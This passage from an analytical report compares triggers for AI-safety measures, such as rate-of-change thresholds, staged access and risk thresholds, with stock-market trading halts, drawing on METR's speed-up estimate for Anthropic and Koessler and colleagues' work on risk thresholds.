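METR's investigation shows how hard it is to tell whether such a trigger has been met, even with extensive access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. It estimated that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

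When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the wider comparison would understate the acceleration.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report expressed less confidence than the public one that the speed-up was below two. The private version's central estimate was just below two, and it said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, which would exceed the threshold of two.

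#### Earlier signals

Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might reasonably trigger less demanding safeguards. Staff productivity is an obvious candidate for such a threshold because a company can ask about it every week. But the company would have to convert productivity into overall progress, and current estimates of how to do that differ widely.

Models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute. Cotra calculates that if compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments matter about equally, and so squares this figure to get a required labour speed-up of four to nine times. Because discoveries become harder to find, the required speed-up today may be about ten times. Anthropic's calculation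 in April implied roughly 40 times.

Anthropic staff informally reported a twelvefold speed-up from internal models, according to Cotra. That is enough under Cotra's estimate but far too little under Anthropic's earlier one. Surveys could therefore prompt an early investigation but would be a poor basis for a halt.

#### Volatility halts in markets

The closest market proposal is to halt trading when prices become unusually volatile, whatever their level. Such a halt could interrupt disorderly trading before prices fell 7%, and a slow decline that gave everyone time to react would not trigger it. The five-second halt in the 2010 flash crash worked somewhat like this, because the exchange acted on how fast it expected prices to fall rather than how far they were below the previous day's close.

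That episode supports very short halts in one contract, but evidence for a market-wide version is lacking. The magnet effect could also be stronger, because in the model by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues volatility rises before a halt, and that rise would help to trigger one.

### Graduated responses

A trigger that fires on weak evidence does less harm if the first response is small. Suppose the loss from a dangerous model is nine times the gain from continuing. If a full halt prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile once the chance of danger reaches 10%. A partial restriction that costs a tenth as much and prevents half the loss is worthwhile at about 2%. (The numbers are invented.)

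Exchanges already take smaller steps for individual shares. American price bands block trades that are too far above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. The limit is 5% for most large shares during most of the day. If trading stays at the edge of a band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses it for five minutes. Because the band moves with the price, a share can fall a long way without a pause if it falls gradually, but a sudden fall soon reaches the limit.

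A short pause seems to have helped in the 2010 flash crash, but the repeated pauses of August 2015 helped much less. For AI, a brief restriction gives enough time to check a strange result or narrow a classifier, but not to invent a new safeguard.

The AI version of a partial halt is staged access. Anthropic's October 2024 safeguard plans included a tiered system for partners who needed looser restrictions. Anthropic would vet each partner's trustworthiness and the benefits of its intended use, which would partly make up for the missing safeguards.

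With Mythos Preview, staged access let defenders start early and gave Anthropic time to prepare safeguards for public release. But the approach gives favoured companies an advantage, and it works only if people cannot get round the restrictions, which a few contractors did. Limiting access to a small group also reveals less about how a model would behave with millions of users.

The stages have to be far enough apart, unlike China's stock-market halts at 5% and 7%. If a developer set its stages two months of ordinary progress apart, a jump equal to five months of progress would pass at least two at once. The developer would then need the safeguards for a later stage before it had time to learn from the earlier ones.

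### Risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold states how much expected harm is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a model must not increase, by more than a set number of percentage points, the chance that cybercriminals cause a set amount of damage.

Other industries already use such limits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

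Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds and safeguards. Suppose society will accept an added chance of one in 10,000 a year that an AI model enables a catastrophic attack, and that 20 groups a year would try to use it for one. The model may then add no more than about one in 200,000 to each group's chance of success. If safeguards stop 99% of the groups, the limit for the unprotected model rises to one in 2,000. The capability threshold would be the point at which the unprotected model passes one in 200,000, and those safeguards would stop being enough at one in 2,000. (The numbers are invented.)

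This calculation gives a reason for each threshold and shows how large a jump the safeguards can withstand, in this case a hundredfold increase in what the model adds. It also allows for dangers that a list of capabilities leaves out. If the limit covered catastrophic harm from any cause, a jump in the model's hacking ability would count towards it.

Nobody can measure these risks well. To show directly that a success rate is below one in 200,000, with the usual 95% confidence, testers would need about 600,000 attempts with no successes. Aircraft engineers cannot observe one-in-a-billion failures either, but they can estimate how often these occur by combining the measured failure rates of many parts. AI developers have no comparable record of attempted attacks, and a tenfold error in the estimated number of groups would move every threshold tenfold.

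Koessler and colleagues argue that fixing the acceptable risk in advance makes it harder to decide later that an inconvenient risk is tolerable, and avoids locking in particular safeguards too early. But a company could respond by producing artificially low risk estimates, and it would still have to weigh harms against benefits and decide how to treat uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits. For now, they want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, with risk thresholds informing decisions without determining them.

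A developer that uses a risk threshold still needs frequent tests and prepared safeguards. The risk estimate can be as misleading as a test score, as Anthropic found with its contractor platforms. Risk thresholds could help most with dangers that nobody listed, which most of the other designs handle poorly.

### The designs compared

In the table, "untested" means that the entry rests on reasoning or modelling, without evidence from AI developers or markets.

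| Design | Gaps | Slow reaction | Unreadable tests and missing domains | Whipsaws | Magnet effects | Rewritten thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffers and forecasts | Help if wider than the jump | Help, untested | No help: Anthropic could not verify its buffer | More false alarms | No evidence | No protection: Anthropic dropped its buffer |
| Protection in advance | Helps if strong enough for the new model | Helps | Helps with unclear tests, not with missing domains | A steady cost replaces sudden ones | No evidence | No evidence |
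| Waits and step limits | Some help, untested | Help, untested | Compute caps need no capability test, untested | A short wait limits the cost, untested | No evidence | No evidence |
| Rate-of-change triggers | May warn of later crossings, untested | Detection can take months | Very hard to read, as METR found | Frequent false alarms in simulations | No evidence for AI; volatility halts could add to them, untested | No protection: Anthropic revised its test twice in 2026 |
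| Graduated responses | Did not prevent them in August 2015 | Help when a quick, crude step exists | Some help, since small steps need less certainty | Cheaper mistakes, untested | Probably worse if steps are close together | No evidence |
| Risk thresholds | No direct help | No direct help | Could cover missing domains, untested | No evidence | No evidence | Could help if regulators set them, untested |
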